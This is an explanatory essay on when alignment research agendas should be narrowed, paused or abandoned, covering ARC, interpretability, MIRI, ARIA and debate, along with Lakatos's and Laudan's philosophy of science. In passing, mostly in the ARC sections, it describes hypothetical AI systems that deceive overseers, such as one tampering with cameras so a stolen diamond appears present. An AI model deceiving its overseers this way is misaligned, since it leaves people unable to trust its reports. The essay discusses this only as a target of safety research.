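# How to judge when an alignment research agenda should be narrowed or abandoned

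## Research agendas, and what it means to narrow or abandon one

AI alignment is the attempt to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend. This is difficult because developers train large neural networks instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Gradient descent adjusts billions of numbers, the network's weights, a little at a time until the network scores well in training, and its makers mostly cannot explain why it works. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, warns that powerful models could do harm if they tried to manipulate and deceive people, and it defines the goal of "intent alignment" as training them to be helpful and honest instead. Researchers want methods that will work on systems more capable than any that exist, so they have to commit years to a line of work before they can test it on such systems.

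A research agenda is a sustained effort with a stated goal, a set of assumptions and a preferred method. Philosophers of science, following Imre Lakatos, call this a "research programme". The ambitious goal is the result that would justify the agenda by itself. A load-bearing assumption is one that, if false, would make that goal unreachable or useless. The theory of change is the chain of steps by which success would make AI safer.

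ARC's agenda has all of these in plain view. Its ambitious goal is a way to find, automatically, explanations of why a trained network behaves as it does. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 as ARC's executive director, names two load-bearing assumptions in *Returning to ARC*: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding such explanations for neural networks is feasible. Christiano thinks the existence of explanations very likely and puts the feasibility of finding them at less than 50-50. The method is to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, rather than running it on many inputs and counting what happens. An ARC researcher gives the theory of change in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026):

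- monitor training to detect structure as it forms in the network;
- convert that structure into advice for an estimator;
- use the estimator to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure;
- train the network until that estimate is acceptably small.

If this worked, developers could learn about a dangerous behaviour too rare to have turned up in any test.

Any one of these parts can fail while the others hold, so it helps to keep them separate. ARC could build an excellent estimator and still lack what the same researcher calls "something to align to", a mathematical definition of the behaviour to reward. The researcher considers this the most neglected part of the agenda. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry on ARC in the 2025 survey Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, also records the agenda's "target case" as the worst case, which is a much more demanding standard than working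 most of the time.

### Four other agendas

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that its ambitious goal is "to fully understand how neural networks work". Researchers look for circuits, small sets of connected parts that produce a given behaviour. They hope to tell an honest model from a scheming one when both behave alike, and to gain knowledge that carries over to later systems.

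The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, wanted to replace gradient descent with a method that people could understand and direct from the start. Its *2018 Update* (2018) describes a search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". MIRI assumed that a powerful AI built on the principles of today's systems would be too opaque to align in practice.

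The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder, designed the Safeguarded AI programme. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's director, Nora Ammann, recounts that it originally set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeeper" frameworks, whose safety others could verify.

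Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018 for questions too hard for a human judge to answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and the judge picks a winner. The hope is that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one, so training systems to win debates would also train them to be honest.

### From continuing to abandoning

When results disappoint, the people in charge of an agenda have several options besides abandoning it. One is to continue as before. Gao favors this, arguing that full understanding of neural networks "might not even be possible" but would bring benefits that are hard to match.

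Narrowing means keeping the agenda but giving up part of its goal, scope or method. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team did this during 2025. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to specific safety problems, which the team tackles with the simplest tools that work. ARC made a milder change the same year. It kept its final goal but chose a smaller next target, understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) credits this change with most of that year's progress, the fastest its author had seen there since 2022.

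A research programme can change its method while keeping its goal. ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI systems that could use its mathematical tools. In November 2025 it announced that it had cancelled the selection of that team because it now expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the same abilities. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA wrote that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged", and it moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. A change of method can become a change of goal, though. When Ammann restated the thesis in May 2026, the restatement also said that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme would aim at society's resilience instead.

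Pausing means stopping active work while recording what would justify starting again. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind did something close to this with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into simpler features a person might recognise. After disappointing results in a test against a method that needs less compute, they said they were "deprioritising" fundamental research on these tools "for the moment".

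An organisation can also hand an agenda over to others who continue the work. MIRI's Agent Foundations team studied the mathematics of reasoning systems that are part of the world they reason about. In June 2024, the team left MIRI to continue as independent researchers. MIRI had first considered redirecting the team, or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own restricted funding (MIRI, 2024).

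Abandoning an agenda means ending work on it with no plan to return. Of these cases, MIRI's search for new foundations comes closest. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts on it. Some staff still kept trying to rescue it.

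### Who decides

After the same three years of work, some of MIRI's staff left for other jobs, some tried to repair the project, and some began different experiments. Whether to continue an agenda depends on how likely it is to succeed, how much success would be worth, and the best other use of the same time or money. The last of these differs between decision-makers, so it is quite possible that none of the staff was making a mistake.

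A researcher is deciding how to spend one career, with one set of skills. MIRI noted that some of the people leaving were particularly suited to the lines of work it was moving away from. For someone like that, the old subject may still be the best one to work on even after it has become less likely to succeed.

A team leader has to compare a research agenda with everything else the organisation could attempt. By 2024 Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that agent foundations would produce significant results in time, and they turned to other priorities. The researchers they had sponsored continued their work elsewhere. Going by MIRI's account, the decision does not seem to have been a judgment on the quality of the team's work, since MIRI praised that work when the team left.

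A funder can usually move money more easily than a researcher can change fields, and may have good reason to stop work that nobody has shown to be flawed. David Dalrymple, who directed Safeguarded AI in 2025, had come to think it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team for the specialised-AI phase. Cancelling so close to the deadline had not occurred to Dalrymple until a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA cancelled the phase because frontier models were improving faster than it had planned for. A group preparing to apply could have concluded only that ARIA no longer needed to pay for its ideas, not that they were bad.

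No one directs the field, but teams' separate choices add up to a portfolio, which can sensibly include bets that look poor individually. Suppose ten agendas each have a 10% chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they will tend to fail together, and the probability could be close to 10%. A disappointing result can therefore be a good reason for one team to change agendas without being a good reason for every team to do so. Google DeepMind accordingly called for more researchers to take the pragmatic approach "on the margin". One commenter on Gao's essay thinks full human understanding of an AI system is unattainable but still wants most of the ambitious agendas in the overall portfolio. Few enough people work on these agendas that single decisions matter. Shallow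 Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on that approach.

### Stopping too late and stopping too early

People stop too late when they stay with an agenda after they could have done more good elsewhere. They mainly lose time, which alignment researchers have less of than most scientists. Soares described the field as working under a deadline. If work goes slowly enough, he argued, its researchers do better to drop it for something that could still affect the first human-level AI systems, even if the slow work might eventually have succeeded. In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on its new foundations, but also disappointment at the concrete results. A year later its leaders had lost hope, and Soares could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a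 flaw in the theory. Such uncertainty makes it easy to go on too long, because a team can always try to execute better next year. But as MIRI acknowledged, trying to rescue an agenda takes time away from finding a better plan.

People give up an agenda too early when its remaining chance of success still justified the work. Christiano uses numerical estimates to argue that ARC's agenda is worth pursuing even though it will probably fall short of its most ambitious goals. Christiano guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Much of the current work could fail at once, for instance if people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Delaying AI development might then give researchers months or years, but probably not decades, so they would need a different method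 that was already well advanced. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time and estimates that, counting smaller benefits too, its next few years of work would cut the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

If those figures are right, the project is well worth running even though it will probably miss its main goal, and closing it would deprive the field of a backup plan. But they are only Christiano's guesses, and he runs the project and was recruiting for it in the same essay. He also concedes a strong objection, that existing methods may well scale and the greater danger is that developers will apply them badly. In that case, the same researchers might do more good by improving how those methods are applied.

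Stopping an agenda too early is also a harder error to detect afterwards than continuing it too long. Reviewers can see how much was spent on the continued work and how little it produced, but they have no record of what the stopped work would have found.

### The dispute in 2026

*Have we already lost?* (2026), an April 2026 blog series on the state of AI safety, assesses several agendas at once. A heading in its second part reads "Ambitious technical research has (largely) not paid out". The series lists ambitious mechanistic interpretability, ARC's agenda, singular learning theory (a mathematical approach to how learning systems generalise) and non-agentic AI scientists (systems that would do science without pursuing goals of their own), and concludes that none "has really paid off in a massive way".

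This is thin evidence of failure. The author reports writing the post very quickly, gave the judgement a single paragraph and did not go through any agenda's results. An agenda could also fall short of "massive" and still produce useful tools. But the rest of the series strengthens the judgement. The author could no longer rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028, which would leave less time for slow work. The third part of *Have we already lost?* adds that improvised, empirical methods of alignment and control had kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected, though they might not continue to. If that is right, the alternatives to an ambitious agenda have become more attractive, even where the agenda's own prospects have not changed.

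People who work on these agendas dispute this pessimism. Four months before the April post, Gao called reports of the death of ambitious interpretability "greatly exaggerated" and pointed to simpler circuits. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which are components that carry information between positions in a text. Each head had 64 channels. Gao's group now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. This is real progress on a small problem, though the comparison is inexact because the group trained its models from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao also reports that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

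Christiano, writing a few months after the April post though not in reply to it, thinks the safety community undervalues work like ARC's. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC said it had much clearer answers to most of the questions raised there in 2026 than in 2025. Christiano describes ARC's current bet as specific and falsifiable, and thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. *A Mike's-Eye View* is similarly direct about the agenda's weakest technical point, the attempt to identify structure inside a network and use it. It says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag".

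## How philosophers of science judge a failing research programme

Both sides of the 2026 dispute can point to the same kind of record, with a few real results, many disappointments, and disagreement about what the disappointments mean. Philosophers of science have argued over such records since the 1960s, mostly using cases from physics and astronomy, where we know how things turned out.

Karl Popper offered the simplest rule. Scientists should say in advance what observation would refute their theory, and give the theory up if somebody makes that observation. A stopping condition is similar. It is a result or date that a team chooses in advance as the trigger for narrowing, pausing or abandoning its agenda.

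In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), a posthumous collection built around a 1970 essay, Lakatos objected that great scientists have rarely followed Popper's rule, and that they were often right not to. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew that it could not properly explain the moon's motion. Copernicus's theory had a worse problem. If the earth moves round the sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year, but for almost three centuries nobody could detect the shift. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), instruments became good enough only in 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the earth moves. If they had applied Popper's rule strictly, they would have rejected a correct idea.

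### The hard core and the protective belt

A theory like Newton's predicts very little by itself. To work out where a planet will appear tonight, an astronomer needs the laws of motion and gravitation, but also the planet's mass and position, an account of how the atmosphere bends light, and the assumption that no unknown body is pulling on the planet. If the planet appears somewhere else, at least one of these must be wrong, but the astronomer cannot tell which by logic alone.

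Lakatos held that scientists who share a research programme agree to keep a few central commitments, the "hard core", and to blame failures on the surrounding assumptions, the "protective belt". They also share a rough plan for improving the belt, which he called the positive heuristic. Newton, for example, first worked out his theory for one point-like planet circling a fixed sun. Then he let both bodies move, added more planets, and gave them all a size. He must have known that his first models were false, and roughly what would replace them, so an observation that contradicted one of them was no reason to doubt gravitation.

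This could excuse any amount of stubbornness, so Lakatos proposed a test to tell the good kind from the bad. It applies to a series of theories, each of which changes the belt to deal with some difficulty in the one before while keeping whatever that one got right. The series is theoretically progressive if every new theory also predicts some unexpected fact, and empirically progressive if observations later confirm some of those predictions. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it fails either. Each change must add predictions, but confirmations need only come now and then.

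Whether a programme is judged to be failing depends heavily on what counts as a new fact. Lakatos at first meant one that nobody yet knew, which proved too strict. Mercury's orbit turns slowly in a way that Newton's theory could not account for. Einstein's theory explained this, but under Lakatos's definition Einstein earned no credit because astronomers had known about the anomaly for decades. Lakatos later accepted his colleague Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact can count as new for a programme if the scientists did not design the programme's core to explain it.

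### A planet that strays from its path

Lakatos invented a case to show how the protective belt works. A physicist uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, but the planet strays from it. The physicist proposes that a second, unseen planet is disturbing the first, and calculates where it must be. Astronomers take three years to build a telescope large enough to see it, but find nothing. The physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the second planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments.

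In the essay's first telling, this continues until the physicist runs out of ideas and the episode lies "buried in the dusty volumes of periodicals". About thirty pages later, Lakatos retells the story as a model of progress, adding that observers eventually verified each prediction. The physicist makes the same moves in both versions. Each move predicts something new that astronomers can look for, so the series is theoretically progressive throughout, but only later observations can show whether it is also empirically progressive.

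In astronomy, the same reasoning succeeded in one case and failed in another. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by calculating the position of an unknown planet, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. He later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way. Astronomers searched for decades for the planet he proposed, which they called Vulcan, but it does not exist. His second proposal was as reasonable as the first, and if anything better supported, because the method had already worked once.

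A change that merely explains a failure away looks different from the start. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom gave a formula for the light that two-atom molecules emit, but measurements contradicted it. Bohr's followers replaced the term m² with m(m+1). The new formula fitted the measurements, but his followers had no other reason for the change, and it led them to no other results. Lakatos took the growing number of such patches as a sign that a great programme was in decline, and within a few years wave mechanics had replaced it. The patches were a bad sign because Bohr's programme could no longer produce such results itself. They were not necessarily false, since wave mechanics later explained Bohr's late ad hoc theories from its own principles.

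Lakatos was also suspicious of patches that make successful predictions but have no connection with the programme's plan. A team can collect real but unrelated small successes this way without getting closer to what it set out to do.

### When may one leave?

None of this determines when to abandon a programme. Lakatos insisted that there is no "instant rationality" in science, because a programme that has been degenerating for years may recover. The theory that heat is the motion of atoms seemed to lag behind its rival for decades, until in 1905 it explained why tiny particles suspended in a liquid jiggle. Experiments that textbooks describe as decisive usually came to be seen that way long afterwards, once a better theory had explained them. Lakatos therefore wanted scientists to shelter a young programme from an established rival for a while, provided it would count as progressive if the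 rival did not exist.

Lakatos did allow one objective reason to reject a programme (that is, to stop working on it), which is that a rival explains everything the old programme explained and goes on to predict more. It is less clear whether he thought scientists should stay with a bad programme when they have no better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he did, because he seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism without first finding another theory of where capitalism is heading. Alignment researchers may well face this question, since an agenda can fail before anyone has a replacement.

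In 1974 Peter Urbach applied Lakatos's method to research on differences in IQ scores between groups, with active help from Lakatos, his teacher. Urbach concluded that the programme that explained the differences by environment was degenerating compared with the one that explained them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported massive rises in scores between one generation and the next. Heredity could not explain such gains, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos's theory allows for such reversals, so the episode does not refute it, but it does suggest that even the people who understood the test best could not use it to tell which programme would do better.

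### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) that a standard of this kind has practical force only if it comes with a time limit, because what looks like degeneration may be the early part of a much longer advance. Without a limit, nobody knows when to apply the standard, and it becomes a "verbal ornament". But setting a limit exposes Lakatos to the complaint he had made against Popper. Feyerabend asked why, if scientists may wait at all, they should not "wait a little longer".

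Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. He held that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, so long as they do not deny its poor record, because "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". He wanted the scores of rival programmes kept public at all times. He also thought that journal editors should refuse stubborn scientists' papers and research foundations should refuse them money. They would then mostly have to persist in private, so his position gives them less freedom than it appears to.

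The reply works reasonably well for a single researcher who can risk being wrong. It sets a rule of honesty that people can break, for instance by claiming after a prediction fails that they had expected the result all along. A theorist who needs only a desk can follow the rule and keep working.

This reply works much less well for funders. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Lakatos as declining to advise grant-giving bodies, but telling foundations to refuse money is advice, and it raises Feyerabend's question again: after how many bad years should they refuse? Lakatos conceded in a footnote that such decisions would be disputable and would require common sense and a chance of appeal. For research that needs staff and computing power, a refusal also ends the work in practice, even if the researchers are free to continue in private. The two halves of the reply, keeping an honest score and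 refusing money, also conflict. If a team can lose its funding by scoring itself honestly, it has a strong reason to make the score look better than it is. A funder who wants candid reports of failure probably has to avoid punishing every failure that a team reports.

The reply also assumes that programmes that have done badly tend to keep doing badly, which Lakatos did not establish. Without that premise, a poor record is no reason to withhold money. Lakatos offered case histories, many of them about programmes that eventually triumphed, and these cannot show how often persistence succeeds. Historians have less reason to write about programmes that people pursued for decades without success. Lakatos also wrote that nobody can predict how a programme will grow. If that were strictly true, a programme's record would not help a funder decide whether to support it.

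The stopping point Feyerabend wanted from the standard can instead come from a funder's own estimates and alternatives. Suppose a funder gives a programme a 50% chance of being sound, and expects a sound programme to have a 30% chance each year of confirming a new prediction, while an unsound one never will. After *n* years without a success, the probability that the programme is sound is 0.7ⁿ/(0.7ⁿ + 1), which is 41% after one year and 14% after five. It never reaches zero, so Lakatos is right that no single failure settles the matter, but the funder can still stop once another use of the money looks better.

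How much a lack of results should count against a programme depends heavily on how fast a sound one would progress. If a sound programme has only a 5% chance of success each year, five years without success lower the probability that the programme is sound from 50% to just 44%. A lack of results is therefore weak evidence against a programme that everyone expected to be slow, which is the sensible part of Lakatos's advice to shelter young programmes. But defenders can also use this as an excuse, because after any bad year they can say that the work was bound to be slow. Their estimate of the pace is much more credible if they wrote it down at the start.

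### Working on an idea without believing it

Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), thought the debate had confused accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, with pursuing it, which means working on it. Scientists often pursue ideas they do not accept, and some work on two incompatible ideas at once. A new idea will nearly always have achieved less than an old one, so if scientists pursued only what they accepted, they would never develop anything new.

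Laudan proposed different measures for accepting and pursuing a research tradition, his name for something close to Lakatos's programme. He scored a tradition by the problems it has solved, weighted by their importance, minus the problems it still faces. He thought scientists should accept the tradition with the highest score, but that it is rational to pursue one whose score is rising faster than its rivals', even if it is still well behind. John Dalton's atomic theory attracted chemists in the early nineteenth century for roughly this reason, when the established chemistry had achieved far more.

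Laudan's account is closer to what a funder or team leader needs. By that account, for instance, Christiano is consistent in pursuing ARC's agenda even though he expects it to miss its most ambitious goals.

The rate of progress is hard to use, however. A young tradition may progress quickly because its founders began with the easiest problems, then slow sharply. A brand-new one has no rate yet. The rate can also depend on the period chosen. A team that had one excellent year after four poor ones looks fast over the last twelve months and slow over five years. Somebody also has to decide how much each solved problem is worth, and the people best placed to judge are usually the ones doing the work. If everyone followed Laudan's rule, they might also crowd into the same tradition. Philip Kitcher, Michael Strevens and Kevin Zollman have studied this problem in their work on how scientists should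 divide their labour.

More recent philosophers have looked for other reasons to pursue an idea. In *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit* (2015), Rune Nyrup argued that there is good reason to investigate a hypothesis that would explain a great deal, whether or not its explanatory power makes it more likely to be true. In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022), Will Fleisher made the related point that a theory can help an inquiry by being easy to test or suggesting new experiments, even though these features aren't evidence that the theory is true. More than a century ago, the American philosopher C. S. Peirce observed that it can make sense to test an unlikely hypothesis first if the test takes little time or money.

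These considerations conflict, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. For example, an idea that would explain everything can be almost impossible to test. Some philosophers doubt that a general criterion exists. Jamie Shaw (2022), in *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness*, drew on Feyerabend to challenge even minimal criteria. Feyerabend thought that science gains when people hold on to ideas despite difficulties while others keep inventing alternatives, and he saw no need to suppress "even the most outlandish product of the human brain".

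Feyerabend's position is a good defence of letting people follow their own ideas at their own expense. It is little help to a funder who has ten proposals and money for three, and who will rank them by some criterion even if nobody can state it. He also did not think such choices have to be arbitrary. He denied that one set of rules fits the whole history of science, but he allowed that people within each episode had reasons that made sense at the time. A funder comparing a handful of alignment agendas needs only reasons that apply to that comparison.

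### What transfers to alignment

Lakatos took truth to be the aim of science, and he could let a programme run for decades. An alignment agenda usually promises to deliver a method, such as a way to detect deception, before some dangerous kind of system arrives. By this measure, a true theory fails if it comes too late, and a tool may succeed, at least while it keeps working, even if its makers misunderstand why it works.

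Lakatos came closest to judging such an agenda when he wrote about Rudolf Carnap, who spent years trying to build a logic that would measure how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. Carnap was not predicting any observations, so Lakatos judged the work by how its problems had changed. Carnap's solutions kept raising new problems, which kept the participants busy. But the work began with the question of how strongly evidence supports real scientific theories, and it ended with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called such a shift degenerating when people end up solving only problems they created themselves, and these problems are less interesting than the original one.

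Alignment researchers who study simplified models could easily drift in the same way, as could anyone doing difficult theoretical work. But a detour is not always a mistake. Newton put off publishing for more than a decade, partly because he had to work out the mathematics for treating planets as solid balls instead of points. His answer went straight back into the calculation of orbits, though someone watching midway through that decade might have thought he had lost his way. It is therefore reasonable to ask what the solution to a sub-problem in an alignment agenda will be used for, and to worry if its only use is in solving another sub-problem.

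Lakatos's idea of a novel prediction has to be adapted for an agenda that promises a method. The prediction can be that the method will succeed at a task where existing methods fail and that its developers did not use while designing it. Researchers working on debate, for example, might predict that judges will answer a new set of questions correctly more often after hearing two AI systems argue than after hearing one give advice. If the prediction holds, debate has produced a result that rival agendas have to match. If it fails and the researchers change the rules of the debate, the new rules count as progress only if they work on further questions. Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with a method that needs less compute was roughly a test of this kind, and the autoencoders did worse.

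Even after a string of such successes, alignment researchers could not yet check their predictions on the systems they care about, as Newton's followers eventually could with the planets. A method may predict well on every current model and then fail on one that is much more capable.

Lakatos's standard applies least well to narrowing. His earlier book on mathematics, *Proofs and Refutations*, follows attempts to prove that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its centre gives 4. One way to save the theorem is to restrict it to solids without holes or tunnels, but this also excludes some shapes for which the formula holds. Taken to the limit, such restrictions reduce the theorem to the tautology that the formula holds for the solids for which it holds. Lakatos was suspicious of such restrictions because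 they give up content to escape a counterexample.

Researchers can narrow an agenda in the same empty way, by promising to explain only the networks their tools can explain. A team that gives up on full understanding and builds a dependable test for one dangerous behaviour also promises less, but it may be right to do so. It seems better to judge a method by whether the smaller promise is still useful to someone outside the agenda, and whether the team now makes a definite prediction that it previously avoided.

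Many alignment agendas are also too young for the comparison Lakatos had in mind. He judged a series of theories, each replacing the last, whereas some agendas have had one main idea and a few years of work. Two or three changes of approach fit almost any interpretation, so calling such an agenda degenerating mostly expresses disappointment. Lakatos would have protected it from early rejection, but his examples of rewarded patience took decades, and alignment researchers may not have that long.

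That deadline at least supplies the time limit that Feyerabend found missing. It comes from outside the agenda, so nobody has to pick an arbitrary number of years, though people disagree widely about when it falls. Soares's argument for dropping work that is too slow therefore applies even to an agenda that is progressive by every standard described here.

Finally, "rival" means something different for alignment agendas than for theories in physics. Wave mechanics and Bohr's theory tried to explain the same atoms, so physicists could see one overtake the other. Debate and mechanistic interpretability do different jobs and compete only for researchers and money. We therefore can't conclude that one is mistaken because the other succeeds, or expect it to work because the other fails.

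Neither Lakatos nor Laudan gives a rule that would settle whether to stop an alignment agenda. An assessor can still take four questions from them:

- When the agenda last ran into a serious failure, did the change that followed lead to a new prediction, and did anyone confirm it on a case that the change was not designed to fit?
- Would the problems that the team is now solving matter to someone who had never heard of the agenda?
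- If the agenda were sound, how many years without a clear success would its supporters have expected, and did they say so beforehand?
- Is it improving faster than the other things the same people could be doing, and does the answer hold over more than the past year?

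## Setting the goal, the assumptions and the stopping conditions in advance

A team can tell whether its agenda is running late only if it wrote down at the start how fast it expected to go. The record can be short. Before the work begins, or at least before the next result comes in, the team should write down:

- the ambitious goal, in terms that an outsider could check;
- each load-bearing assumption, with a probability that it holds;
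- the next milestone, a result that would be more likely if the assumptions hold than if they fail;
- the date by which a sound agenda should have reached it;
- what the team will do if it misses.

The last item turns a milestone into a stopping condition. Without it, people whose jobs and reputations by then depend on the answer will argue about what a missed milestone means. The team can write "Carry on, but with a lower estimate", as long as it also writes down the new estimate.

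Giving each assumption its own probability shows which ones are most doubtful. If an agenda needs three assumptions, and each has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones hold, there is a 12.5% chance that all three hold. That may surprise people who felt fairly comfortable with each one. The probabilities also help decide what to test first. An assumption at 40% should probably be tested before one at 95%, especially if the test takes little work.

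### How informative is a milestone?

Suppose an assessor gives an agenda a 10% chance of being viable. A viable agenda would reach the next milestone on time with probability 0.8, and an unviable one with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the agenda is viable after a miss:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 2.7%

After a pass it is:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

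Now suppose the milestone is vague, such as "make substantial progress on understanding small networks". A viable agenda might pass with probability 0.6 and an unviable one with probability 0.5, because almost any team can point to some progress. After a year of work, a miss would lower the assessor's 10% estimate that the agenda is viable only to about 8%, and a pass would raise it only to about 12%.

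The ratio between the two probabilities determines how far a result moves the odds. In the sharp case, a miss is four times as likely for an unviable agenda, so it divides the odds of viability by four, from 1 to 9 to 1 to 36. The same ratio applies whatever the starting odds, so people who disagree about an agenda can still agree on a milestone for it. A sceptic who starts at 1% would move to about 4% after a pass and to about a quarter of a percent after a miss.

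A milestone for deciding when to stop should also be easier than one for deciding when to expand. An agenda might start with a 10% chance of being viable. If a viable agenda would reach an easy milestone 99% of the time and an unviable one would reach it 70% of the time, passing raises that chance only to 14%, while missing lowers it to 0.4%. For a hard milestone that a viable agenda would reach 30% of the time and an unviable one 1% of the time, passing raises the chance to 77%, while missing lowers it only to 7%. Teams like to announce hard milestones because they are more exciting, but missing one is a poor reason to stop.

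All these inputs are guesses, so the decimals mean little. The exercise is still useful because the team has to ask how often an agenda that was not going to work would pass the milestone anyway. If nobody on the team can answer that, they do not yet have a milestone.

### Why conditions written afterwards are weaker evidence

Suppose the same team tries five different things in a year, and an unviable agenda has a 20% chance of succeeding at each. At the end of the year the team describes its best result as the milestone it was aiming for. An unviable agenda will have at least one success with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and a viable one almost always will. The announced success therefore raises the assessor's probability that the agenda is viable from 10% to only about 14%, whereas success at a single task named in advance would have raised it to 31%. This can happen without any dishonesty,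 since the team may sincerely believe that the task it succeeded at was the important one.

Anyone who knows a project well can think of reasons why a failed test was unfair, and some of those reasons will be correct. A team may discover halfway through the year that its milestone was badly chosen, and it would be silly to hold the team to it. The sensible rule is to let the team change the milestone before the result is in, as long as it records the date and the reason. A change made after the result does not cancel the miss.

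### ARC before it had a benchmark

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) worked for several years before it had a milestone of this kind. Its early work was on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI to report what it believes rather than what it predicts a human would think. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. If the AI tampers with the cameras, they keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it, and a human watching them thinks it is still there. ARC wanted a way to make the AI report the theft.

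One way to do this would be to find out why the cameras show a diamond. In 2022 ARC proposed a theory of heuristic arguments, which make a mathematical conclusion likely without proving it. For example, mathematicians have long believed that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, because primes thin out at a known rate and otherwise behave roughly as if they were scattered at random. ARC hoped to invent a formal language for such arguments, so that a computer could build an explanation of a neural network during training. No human would need to understand it. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe, or to detect when a good-looking output, such as the camera images of the diamond, had an unusual cause. ARC calls the second use mechanistic anomaly detection.

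ARC acknowledged in November 2025 that it had previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". Without a benchmark, it could not have set a condition for stopping work on its goals.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on this theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after becoming very sceptical that it would succeed. ARC supported Matolcsi in writing up the reasons. On 3 May 2025, Hilton (2025) recommended the three resulting posts in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, a notice on ARC's blog.

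Matolcsi worried most about what an explanation has to cover. A language model that reads "Barack" will predict "Obama". The reason lies in American history, not inside the network, so an explanation has to treat the pairing as a brute fact about the training data. Matolcsi called such facts empirical regularities. But if the method allows brute facts too readily, it could also allow "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", which is the behaviour that might conceal deception. ARC had no principled way to decide which regularities to accept.

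A related problem was capacity allocation, or how to divide a limited computing budget. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without having learned that gravity explains both. An algorithm that looks for good explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used, before it reached anything to do with deception. Matolcsi saw no plan for preventing this.

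Explanations that appeal to goals also caused trouble. People explain why a shop's shelves are full of food by saying that competent staff want to stock them. If ARC's method accepted "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" as an explanation, it could not distinguish between an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

Matolcsi also doubted the underlying assumption, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle. It holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. The ARC team had failed to find one for the Hadamard conjecture, a statement about square grids of 1s and −1s that nearly all mathematicians believe. ARC was therefore committed to saying that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed a simple reason for it.

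By Matolcsi's account, ARC's researchers at the time usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance. Matolcsi, a critic of the agenda, gave them about 0%, partly out of a worry that any larger number would, given the stakes, be an argument for staying. This wasn't a literal zero, since Matolcsi also described a result that would change it. ARC was then trying to explain small networks that gradient descent had trained on simple tasks, such as picking out the second-largest number in a list. If one method could explain several such networks doing different tasks, Matolcsi would be "extremely impressed and surprised" and would have hope for the wider agenda. Success on a single task would count for much less. This is a better milestone than any ARC had published by then.

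An ARC researcher replied to the posts and defended the more limited aim of developing a formal framework that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks. After some discussion, the researcher conceded that any realistic use in alignment would have to address the question of empirical regularities.

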